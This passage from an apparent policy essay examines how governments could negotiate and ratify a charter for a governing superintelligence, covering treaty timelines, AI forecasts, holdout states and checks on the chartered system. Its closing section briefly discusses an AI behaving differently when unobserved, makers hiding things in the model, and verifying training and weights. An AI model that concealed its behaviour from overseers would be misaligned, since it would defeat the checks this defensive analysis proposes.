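A charter that took effect a year after the first superintelligence was built would be worth little, because its builder would no longer need anyone's consent. Governments would have to agree on a text and ratify it before the system was built. How quickly they could do this depends partly on how many take part and what each can withhold.

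### Who would sit at the table

Together, the United States and China could withhold most of the world's advanced computing and the developers who use it. A charter that either country declined to join would leave out a likely builder of a rival system.

The states that control chip supply could withhold new hardware. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes a supply chain that depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs many of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds key machines for TSMC. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories produce all the processor dies. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore slow any project in the long run, but they couldn't take back chips already sold. Taiwan would also need a way to take part, since China would object to its signing as a state. It joined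 the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and a charter could use a similar formula.

Russia, France and Britain have much less computing power, but each could veto a Security Council resolution endorsing the charter. All three also have nuclear weapons, so nobody could easily force an unwelcome ruling on them.

Most other states would probably negotiate through groups. The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries, could by itself supply the two-thirds majority that the General Assembly needs for important questions. The European Union could close its market to companies that ignored the charter, but some companies would rather stay out than comply. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has already withheld one model from the EU.

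AI companies would have no vote, but they hold the model weights and employ the people who can train and repair the system. Scher lists this as a difference from nuclear weapons, which governments own. A government can order a company to hand over its weights, but it can't easily make the engineers do good work afterwards. Intelsat's founders dealt with a milder version of this problem in 1964 by writing two linked agreements. Governments signed one, and the telecommunications bodies that would pay for the satellites signed the other. A private company, COMSAT, signed the second agreement for the United States.

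### Getting consent at home

An American president could choose among three procedures. One is a treaty, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. Andersson Sundén and colleagues call this the highest bar among democracies. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and it did not approve the Genocide Convention until 1986, 37 years after the General Assembly adopted it.

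A congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in both houses of Congress. The United States joined the World Trade Organization this way, and in 1972 Congress used a joint resolution to approve a five-year agreement with the Soviet Union limiting missiles. But opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes to end debate, unless Congress has agreed in advance on a faster procedure. They could also argue that an agreement this important has to be a treaty. In 2001, a federal appeals court declined to decide whether the North American Free Trade Agreement had to be a treaty, calling it a matter for the elected branches.

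The president can also make an executive agreement alone. This is by far the fastest way, but the next president can withdraw just as quickly, and the agreement can't override an act of Congress or authorise spending that Congress has not approved. It might be enough to set up a joint register of datacentres, but it probably couldn't oblige American companies to obey an AI.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties. It has about 175 members, meets roughly every two months and does not defy the Communist Party's leadership in public. It took less than four months to approve the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the real bargaining happens earlier, between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. This bargaining can last indefinitely. China signed the test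 ban treaty in 1996 and still has not ratified it.

The European Union would be the slowest of the three. A charter would almost certainly involve both EU and national powers, so it would need the approval of the EU's Council, the European Parliament and all 27 member states under their own procedures. For example, in October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region with about 3.6 million people, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, but at the end of 2025 several member states still had not ratified it.

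Strict terms may not be the main obstacle to ratification. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements and found no statistically significant link between the number of verification measures in an agreement and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. If anything, signatories ratified agreements with more verification slightly more often. The researchers suspect that domestic politics explains the gap between signing and ratifying, though their data can't prove it. None of the 128 agreements gave a machine authority over its members, so strict terms could still be the main obstacle for a charter that does.

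### Constitutional limits

Some governments could not ratify a charter with their parliaments' approval alone. In December 1986 Raymond Crotty, an Irish economist, went to court to stop Ireland from ratifying the Single European Act. Part of the Act committed the twelve members of the European Community to try to form a common foreign policy, mostly by consulting each other. In April 1987 the Irish Supreme Court ruled three to two that the government could not limit its freedom in foreign policy in this way without a referendum. Ireland held one that May, and about 70 percent voted in favour. The Act took effect in July, six months late for all twelve countries.

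The same court stopped Ireland from ratifying the Canadian trade agreement in 2022. Irish courts would have had to enforce awards by the agreement's investment tribunals almost automatically, and a majority of the judges thought this took too much power from the courts. Most of the judges also thought Ireland could solve the problem by changing its arbitration law to let courts refuse an award that conflicted with the constitution. A charter could include a similar safeguard, but it would give every state a lawful way to escape an inconvenient ruling.

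The German Constitutional Court's judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, in June 2009, set broader limits. The court let Germany ratify the treaty once parliament had strengthened its own role in EU decisions, and parliament did so in less than three months. But the court said Germany may not let the EU decide how far the EU's own powers extend. German voters must also keep real influence, through their parliament, over matters such as criminal law, the use of force, public spending and education. If Germany wanted to join a European federal state, its people would first have to adopt a new constitution.

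These limits would constrain a governing AI much more than they did the EU. German ministers vote in the EU's Council, and Germans elect members of its Parliament, so an EU law has some connection to German voters. An AI's ruling might have none beyond the original vote on the charter. The German judges were also reassured by each member's right to leave the Union, but a governing AI might be powerful enough to stop a state from leaving. An AI with final authority to interpret its charter would also decide the extent of its own powers, which the court forbade.

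American courts have similar doubts about international bodies that make law. The members of the Montreal Protocol decide how much of certain banned chemicals each country may still use. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American courts cannot enforce such decisions as law. One reason was that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about giving legislative power to an international body. The United States had taken part in those decisions, but it would have no vote in the decisions of a governing AI.

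A narrow mandate would avoid many of these constitutional problems. If the AI only ruled on whether datacentres complied with agreed limits, and national officials enforced its rulings under national law, most courts could probably accept the arrangement. A general mandate might require new constitutions in several countries, and nobody could say how long that would take.

### How long treaties take

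The largest datasets come from outside arms control. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* covers 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. On average, 28 months passed between the announcement of talks and a deal, though some took much longer. Negotiations lasted longer when more countries took part, especially if they came from different regions. Global trade rounds have also taken longer with more members. The first, in 1947, took eight months and ended with 19 members, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months and ended with 125.

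Ratification then adds a second delay. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a table compiled by KEI, an American nonprofit that works on intellectual property, gives dates for 50 treaties. The median time from agreement to entry into force was about 22 months for treaties not mainly about intellectual property and over three and a half years for those that were.

Adding 28 and 22 months gives 50 months, or a little over four years, from the start of talks to a binding treaty. This is a rough estimate because it adds a mean to a median and combines trade deals with treaties on subjects from climate to children's rights.

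A charter would probably take longer than the 28-month average, which counts only talks that succeeded. Konken and Lee (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, found that a third of investment treaty negotiations by the United States and Canada failed, as did half of their trade negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements on many subjects, governments bargained twice as long over those without an end date. This supports Fearon's argument about lasting agreements, and a charter enforced by a superintelligence would last longer than most.

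It may also matter who makes the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements. When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. The security talks may have taken longer because organisations tend to take up the hardest security problems. Still, the finding gives supporters of a charter some reason to want the United States or China, rather than the UN, to propose the first draft.

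Individual cases show where the time goes:

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Talks to signature | Signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 4.8 years | 2 months |
| Intelsat interim agreement | After Aug 1962 | Aug 1964 | Aug 1964 | Under 2 years | Same day |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Aug 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
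| Law of the sea | Dec 1973 | Dec 1982 | Nov 1994 | 9 years | 11.9 years |
| Montreal Protocol | Dec 1986 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 9 months | 1.3 years |
| Chemical weapons convention | 1980 | Jan 1993 | April 1997 | About 13 years | 4.3 years |
| Comprehensive test ban | Jan 1994 | Sept 1996 | Not in force | 2.7 years | Over 30 years so far |
| High seas treaty | Sept 2018 | Sept 2023 | Jan 2026 | 5 years | 2.3 years |
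| WHO pandemic agreement | Feb 2022 | Text adopted May 2025 | Not in force | 3.2 years to adoption | – |

The seven agreements in force took a median of about five years from start to finish, close to the estimate from the larger datasets. The start dates are somewhat arbitrary. For example, UN members had discussed the high seas treaty for more than a decade before the formal conference opened.

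Governments often agree early by leaving out the hardest part, which causes problems later. They adopted the pandemic agreement without an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, and had to negotiate the annex before any state could sign. Rich countries stayed out of the law of the sea convention because of its rules on seabed mining, which governments had to rewrite in 1994. The comprehensive test ban failed at ratification, because 44 named states must all ratify it before it can take effect.

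One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the negotiations took about two years and ended with the opening for signature in September 2024. ASIL notes that the convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. Its parties agree to make sure that AI respects human rights, which is much easier for states to accept than an AI's authority.

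The Security Council can act much faster than states can negotiate and ratify a treaty. It imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. If superintelligence were only months away, a Council resolution might be the only binding instrument that could be adopted in time, provided no permanent member vetoed it.

### How much time is left

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80 percent likely that most of the panel would agree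 before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 2047. Without assuming that AGI arrives this century, the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent.

The shortest recent timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.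 Of these milestones, this one is closest to superintelligence.

The table measures time from early December 2026 to the end of each forecast year. The last column shows when talks would have to begin to produce a binding treaty in time, if they took 50 months.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Time left | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (likely) | 13 months | October 2023 |
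| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually everything | 2027 (35–65%) | 13 months | October 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2039 (25%) | 13 years | October 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 (median) | 21 years | October 2043 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 (median) | 24 years | October 2046 |

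Governments have plenty of time if the panel's dates are right, but if the shortest forecast is right, they should have started negotiating before the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023.

The short forecast relies heavily on one estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused most of the increase. This surprised the forecasters, because three months earlier even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4 percent. They say they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

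In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that they reacted too strongly. Some of the faster progress probably came from giving researchers more computing power for experiments. Anthropic's staff also seem to have overstated how much AI helps them. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the typical answer was 40 percent, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

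The most important objection for a charter is that faster AI research may not lead directly to superintelligence. Progress in other fields may depend on data that takes time to collect, and METR's estimate provides no evidence on whether it does.

Recent experience, however, is evidence against long timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts about the 2040s, but the results are a reason not to plan around the panel's median. If a government prepares too early, it wastes some diplomats' time, which is a much smaller loss than having no agreement when it needs one.

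All the dates from the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast from the group, makes clear that the dates describe the fastest technically feasible progress.

### Ways to go faster

Governments could start from a finished draft. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a treaty to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but the Soviet Union rejected it. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the three governments became more willing to compromise, and in July 1963 they needed only eleven days in Moscow to turn the draft into the Partial Test Ban Treaty. They left out the disputes that had held up the talks for years, above all the one over inspections for underground tests.

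A treaty text written in advance can quickly become outdated in a field like AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says its thresholds are guesses and that annexes would hold most of the details, so officials could revise them without renegotiating the treaty. Less encouragingly, its footnotes point out that the American and Soviet governments took nine years of intermittent talks to reach the START treaty of 1991, despite long experience negotiating nuclear limits.

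A small founding group also saves time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and notes that some of their supporters think a bilateral treaty is more feasible in the short term. The United States deliberately began Intelsat with a small group, which finished the interim agreement in under two years. The permanent agreements, which had to be open to every member of the UN's telecommunications union, took about four years, from February 1969 to February 1973, according to Forethought's chronology.

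Willing states can also agree on a deadline and let a majority decide. A UN forum that required consensus had made little progress on cluster munitions, so in 2007 a group of states began its own talks, known as the Oslo Process. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, credit its success to four choices: states accepted the goal before joining, set a two-year limit, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China have not signed. A norm against cluster munitions can still do some good without those three, but a governing AI would have little reach without the two leading AI powers.

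Provisional application lets states follow a treaty before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this if the treaty says so or the negotiators agree. In January 1948 the United States and seven other countries began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally while they waited for a larger trade organisation. The US Congress never approved that organisation, and the agreement was still being applied provisionally when the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Provisional application can also create serious obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal relied on that provisional application to order Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

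A state that is applying a treaty provisionally can normally stop by announcing that it won't join. That would be little protection once a superintelligence was running, because states might no longer be able to refuse. A charter could avoid this danger by letting states open the register, train the inspectors and count the chips provisionally, but giving the AI no powers until the charter was in force. Legislatures would then vote before the AI received powers that they couldn't take back.

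Interim agreements are quicker to negotiate because states bargain less over terms that will expire. But the promise of later talks would be worth little if the leading power built superintelligence in the meantime.

In a crisis, governments can adopt or join a treaty much faster than usual. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it entered into force that October. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Three weeks later, under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the chemical weapons convention and agreed to apply it at once. Inspectors arrived on 1 October.

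The accident convention was a modest agreement that requires states to report an accident, and Syria joined a treaty that others had spent thirteen years writing. Frightened governments might approve a governing AI just as quickly, but they would be making a much larger commitment with less time to study it. A crisis involving a superintelligence might also leave nobody able to negotiate. Wan and colleagues think the best time is earlier, when governments can see the danger but their armed forces do not yet depend on the technology. That chance can pass; they count 17 new arms control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

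### Whether AI or a pause could help

AI can already translate a treaty, check it for contradictions and compare it with earlier ones in minutes, but writing is only part of the work. If drafting, translation and legal checks take up a third of the 50 months and AI cuts that to nothing, the treaty would still take 33 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even superintelligence might not speed up such negotiations dramatically, as long as people make the decisions. They have fixed terms of office and may not change their beliefs as fast as the technology changes.

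Elections can also undo negotiators' work. If talks began in January 2027 and took 50 months, the charter would enter into force in March 2031, more than two years into the next American presidency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the longer a treaty waits for ratification, the more likely it is that a new government will no longer want it. In 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Obama administration had signed in 2013 and the Senate had never approved.

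AI might help more with the bargaining itself. Each government could privately tell an AI system which concessions it would accept, and the system could look for a deal without revealing those concessions to the other governments. The governments would have to trust that the system did not favour its maker or the governing AI that the charter would create.

Another approach is to delay the technology with a pause. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, a treaty that took 50 months to complete would need a pause of about 37 months. A small group that moved as fast as Intelsat's founders would need about 11 months. The two presidents could begin a pause by executive agreement, but each would want proof that the other had stopped, so they would need much of the charter's inspection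 system before the charter was in place.

Researchers could also keep finding better methods during the pause. If the computing needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, after three years the same chips could do what would once have taken 27 times as many. The first large training run after the pause might then produce a system far more capable than any yet tested. To prevent this, the pause would have to restrict research as well as training, and limits on research are much harder to verify. If governments maintained both restrictions for three years, they would also show that they could hold back superintelligence without an AI to enforce the rules, and some of them might then see no reason to ratify the charter.

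## Dealing with states that refuse to join

Even if governments ratified a charter in time, some states would probably stay out, and one of them might build a rival superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted advanced AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries could therefore start a charter by themselves, but they would soon have to deal with other states.

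### What a treaty can do to outsiders

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state without its consent. Article 35 adds that a non-party takes on an obligation only if the treaty's parties intended this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to give because Article 36 presumes that a state assents to them. A charter could therefore promise every country access to new medicines, but it could not oblige a non-party to close a datacentre without its written acceptance.

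Some lawyers argue that a treaty can bind states that haven't joined it if it settles the status of a place, such as a demilitarised island or an international canal, or if world peace depends on it. Several Soviet authors used the second argument to claim that the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound states that had never joined. Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, rejects both arguments. He thinks outsiders must respect a canal treaty only because they have accepted it, perhaps tacitly, or because its rules have become customary law. *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* disagrees, arguing that such treaties can affect outsiders even if their rules have not become customary law. That argument probably wouldn't cover a charter, since it would regulate what states do on their own soil.

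A ban on unlicensed superintelligence could become customary law if states generally followed it and regarded it as binding. The International Court of Justice suggested in 1969 that a treaty rule can become custom if enough states accept it, including those it specially affects. Schweisfurth prefers a stricter view, under which custom binds only the states that have recognised it. Even under the Court's approach, a state close to building a superintelligence would be specially affected, so its refusal would count heavily against the ban becoming custom. A Chapter VII resolution would avoid this problem, because UN members have already agreed to obey the Security Council.

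Non-parties have much less protection against indirect pressure. Schweisfurth distinguishes a state's legal rights from its interests, which other states may harm by treaty. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1983, members had to limit coffee imports from non-members whenever export quotas were in force. Non-members could expect to sell less coffee, but the agreement imposed no duty on them. Charter members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders on the same basis, unless they had promised otherwise in a trade agreement.

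### Why a state might refuse

The right response depends on the reason for the refusal:

| Reason for refusing | What might work | What probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a lead in AI | Cutting off chips, or offering a larger share of control | Ordinary trade limits |
| Free riding on the safety others pay for | Benefits for members only, and trade limits | Appeals to the common good |
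| Holding out for better terms | A deadline, and a credible plan to go ahead without it | Letting it block entry into force |
| Objecting in principle to rule by an AI | Letting it accept safety limits without the AI's authority | Money or threats |

Governments don't always give their real reasons for refusing to join, and a free rider or a state with a secret project would probably claim to object on principle. One way to test a stated objection is to offer terms that meet it. For example, a government that objects only to taking orders from a machine should be willing to let human inspectors visit its datacentres.

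### What happened to earlier holdouts

India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five powers keep their nuclear weapons. India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. Pakistan would not join unless India did, and tested its own weapons a few weeks after India's 1998 tests. Israel never joined either, and neither confirms nor denies having a bomb. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the SIPRI yearbook, lists all three among the nine nuclear-armed states. The yearbook estimates that India has 190 warheads and Pakistan 170, according to *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (National Herald, 2026).

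The penalties for India did not last. After its 1974 test, exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which from 1992 generally refused to supply states that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. In September 2008, after a three-year American campaign, the group exempted India (Arms Control Association, *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*). *Missed Opportunity* (Squassoni, 2008) called the decision a serious blow to the system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Members of a superintelligence charter could be similarly tempted to exempt any holdout large enough to be a valuable partner.

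North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 1993, but suspended the decision one day before it took effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested its first bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm. Iran might leave too. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in November, and Ebrahim Azizi, who heads a parliamentary commission, told RIA Novosti that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities. The treaty's members are poorly placed to respond together. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) reports that their review conference in May ended in deadlock over Iran.

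The United States has not joined the law of the sea convention, which put the International Seabed Authority in charge of deep-sea mining in international waters. The Senate has not approved the convention, even though the 1994 changes to its mining rules were largely meant to meet American objections. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Five days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit through its American subsidiary, although the Authority and China objected to the policy. Drafters of a charter should therefore be slow to make concessions to a government that cannot deliver ratification in return.

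The United States opposes the International Criminal Court, which can try a non-member's citizens for crimes they commit on a member's territory. A 2002 American law lets the president use all necessary means to free Americans the court detains. The United States also got about a hundred governments to promise not to hand over its citizens to the court, and cut military aid to some that refused. It imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and again from 2025, which made ordinary banking difficult for them. The court has survived, but a governing AI might be easier to disrupt, since it would probably depend on American chips and cloud services.

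### Keeping holdouts from blocking the charter

The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it, and nine of them have not. These include the United States, China, India and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. India had said before the text was final that it would not sign. Requiring every state to ratify is risky even when all of them are well disposed. If each of the 44 had an independent 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify is 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 percent. If any 40 were enough, the chance would be 99.8 percent.

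The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has done some good even though it is not in force, since North Korea was the only state known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. States can follow a norm against testing before a treaty binds them, but a governing AI would have no authority until its charter took effect.

If a treaty does not specify when it enters into force, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every state that negotiated it, so drafters should include a ratification threshold. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications, from countries that together used two-thirds of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and no single country used enough to block the treaty. The same formula would not work for computing power, because the United States has about 75 percent of the total in Pilz and colleagues' data and could block any threshold above 25 percent.

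The threshold might instead be the United States, China and any twenty other states. No other state could then block the charter by itself.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

A governing AI could enforce its charter once it was running, but states would have to join before then. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

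Suppose each of ten identical states can pay 10 for a safety measure worth 4 to every state, including itself. If all ten pay, each gains 40 − 10 = 30. A state that pays alone loses 6, so none will act by itself.

With three members, each gains 12 − 10 = 2. If one left, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they would stop and the state that left would get nothing. All three therefore stay. But a fourth state already gets 12 outside the treaty and would get only 16 − 10 = 6 by joining. The treaty stays at three members, although everyone would be better off with ten.

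In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett explained how the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem. Its members stopped importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it complied with the protocol's controls. From 1990, rich members also paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009. It is hard to separate the effect of the threat of trade restrictions from that of the funding, and cheaper substitutes also helped.

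Trade limits become more effective as more states join. Suppose staying out of a charter costs a state 5 percent of its income multiplied by *m*, the share of world trade inside, while joining costs 3 percent. It joins when

5m > 3, or m > 0.6

Suppose joining costs a state 3 percent of its income, and members limit trade with states that stay out. When members account for 40 percent of world trade, those limits cost an outsider only 2 percent of its income, so outsiders stay out and members would do better to leave. At 80 percent, the limits cost 4 percent and everyone wants to join. The founders therefore need members to account for more than 60 percent of world trade, and they could delay the limits until then. They could also pay states to join. A payment worth 1 percent of income would cut the cost of joining to 2 percent and lower the tipping point to 40 percent.

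The threat of lost trade will not work on a state that is close to building its own superintelligence. Suppose the state values winning the race at ten times its annual income and thinks it has a 1 percent chance. Giving up that chance would cost it the equivalent of 10 percent of its income. With the usual 3 percent, joining would cost 13 percent, while staying out would never cost more than 5 percent. Even if every other state had joined, it would join only if it put its chance of winning below 0.2 percent. It might also expect to win before the lost trade did much damage.

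### Good standing and the supply of chips

Unlike ordinary trade limits, cutting off a state's chips reduces its chance of winning. If that chance fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent in the example, joining would cost the state a total of 4 percent of income, and it would join once *m* passed 80 percent. Cutting off chips would have less effect on a state that already had enough of them or had a much better algorithm.

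MacAskill's plan for Forethought would let only members buy frontier chips, but it would reward non-members in good standing. A non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission, and has not attacked a member, for example by hacking. It could then buy access to the project's models, trade in products that AI develops, and receive a share of the profits and a promise of a fair share of newly valuable resources. The project would cut non-members that don't meet these conditions out of all AI-related trade.

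The profits could matter to small countries. If all 193 UN members were in good standing and the project made $1 trillion a year, a country of one million people would get about $265 million, or $265 a person. A country of 50 million would get about $564 million, or $11 a person, because half of the reserved share is split equally among countries.

Good standing suits a state that objects to rule by an AI, because the state can qualify by refraining from certain training runs, without having to obey anyone. But the project's members decide who qualifies, and the draft treaty gives non-members no appeal. Members could therefore deny a country good standing to punish it for something unrelated to AI. A charter that adopted good standing should let a court review the decision.

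MIRI's drafts are harsher. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. They would also need permission to sell non-parties other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include those in phones and laptops. This would put great pressure on governments to join, but much of the burden would fall on ordinary people. Scher and colleagues would also offer rewards for joining, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

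If a state or company still appeared to be working towards superintelligence, the earlier draft would, except in an emergency, have parties try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Evidence that sanctions work is mixed. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), judged them at least partly successful in about a third of cases. Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), had examined 40 cases that an earlier edition counted as successes and accepted only five.

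As a last resort, the draft lets any party sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its datacentre, whether or not the target has joined the treaty. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and may not aim at conquest or regime change. The executive council reviews it only afterwards. Parties promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but under Article 34 that promise would not bind a non-party. A non-party could regard the attack as an act of war and respond with force, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

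### Acting against a state that never consented

Nobody can give an AI a right that they do not have. Defenders of the International Criminal Court use similar reasoning to justify its trials of non-members' citizens, arguing that the member state where the crime took place could have tried them itself. By the same logic, members could let a governing AI close a foreign company's datacentre on their own soil, but not one in a country that had refused the charter, unless they had the right to close it themselves.

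The MIRI draft bases that right on self-defence and argues that a threat from superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend it to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is at most an early step towards one. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor and called this self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike, and Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme.

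The law could be wrong for this case. One country's superintelligence might kill or subjugate people everywhere, and those people never consented to that risk. Requiring the builder's consent to restrictions would let one government decide for eight billion people, and waiting for an attack might mean waiting until nobody could resist it. People already accept this reasoning when a city bans storing explosives in a block of flats.

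One argument against forcing states to join is self-determination. Under the human rights covenants of 1966, all peoples may freely determine their political status, and a people could reasonably decide that no machine should rule it. Another is that the AI might turn out to be misaligned, in which case the countries that had refused it might be the only ones still able to resist. An AI that could act against anyone it considered dangerous would also be deciding whether its own rivals were dangerous.

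False accusations would be common even with good evidence. Suppose the AI examines 1,000 suspicious sites in non-member countries, ten of which hide a real project. If it recognises 99 percent of the real projects and wrongly accuses 2 percent of the innocent sites, it would accuse about thirty sites, about twenty of them innocent. Human inspectors could clear most of those twenty if the host governments let them in, so members should offer an inspection before they consider force.

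The security argument justifies stopping a dangerous project but not governing the country where it is located. A state that refuses the charter should keep its own laws and government, and the AI should have no say over either. Member governments should make any decision to use force against a training run and answer for it, with the AI supplying evidence that outsiders can check.

Even with this limited power in place, a holdout that could never build its own superintelligence would always depend on the good behaviour of one it had rejected. Under a prohibition treaty it would give up the same technology, but so would everyone else. A state that objects to a governing AI could therefore reasonably accept a worldwide ban on superintelligence but resist a ban that exempts the governing AI.

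## Checking and switching on the chartered system

The charter's members would depend on the governing AI's good behaviour just as much as states that refused to join. Before switching it on, they would need to know that the system in the datacentres is the one they agreed to, that it has the agreed values, and that it doesn't secretly serve one of them. No earlier treaty required its members to verify such things. The AI might also behave differently when it isn't being observed, a problem that inspectors counting missiles don't face.

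### Training the system under joint supervision

The quickest way to build the system would be for one company to train it in its own country and hand it over, but the other members would then have to find anything its makers had hidden in it. Members could instead train it together, at a site where staff from each bloc watch every step.

The supervisors' main evidence would be a complete record of the training, including the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed checking this kind of record by rerunning randomly chosen stretches of the training. If a rerun does not produce the next saved weights, the original training used different data or code from what was recorded.

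When training ends, each member would compute a fingerprint of the system's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of them. Each would compute it again on the day they switch the system on, and a mismatch would mean somebody had changed or swapped the system. A match would show that the system is the one they trained, but not what its values are. If existing AIs write the training code, as the two rival AIs do in AI 2027, the supervisors would also have to check those AIs.

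### What inspectors would get to see

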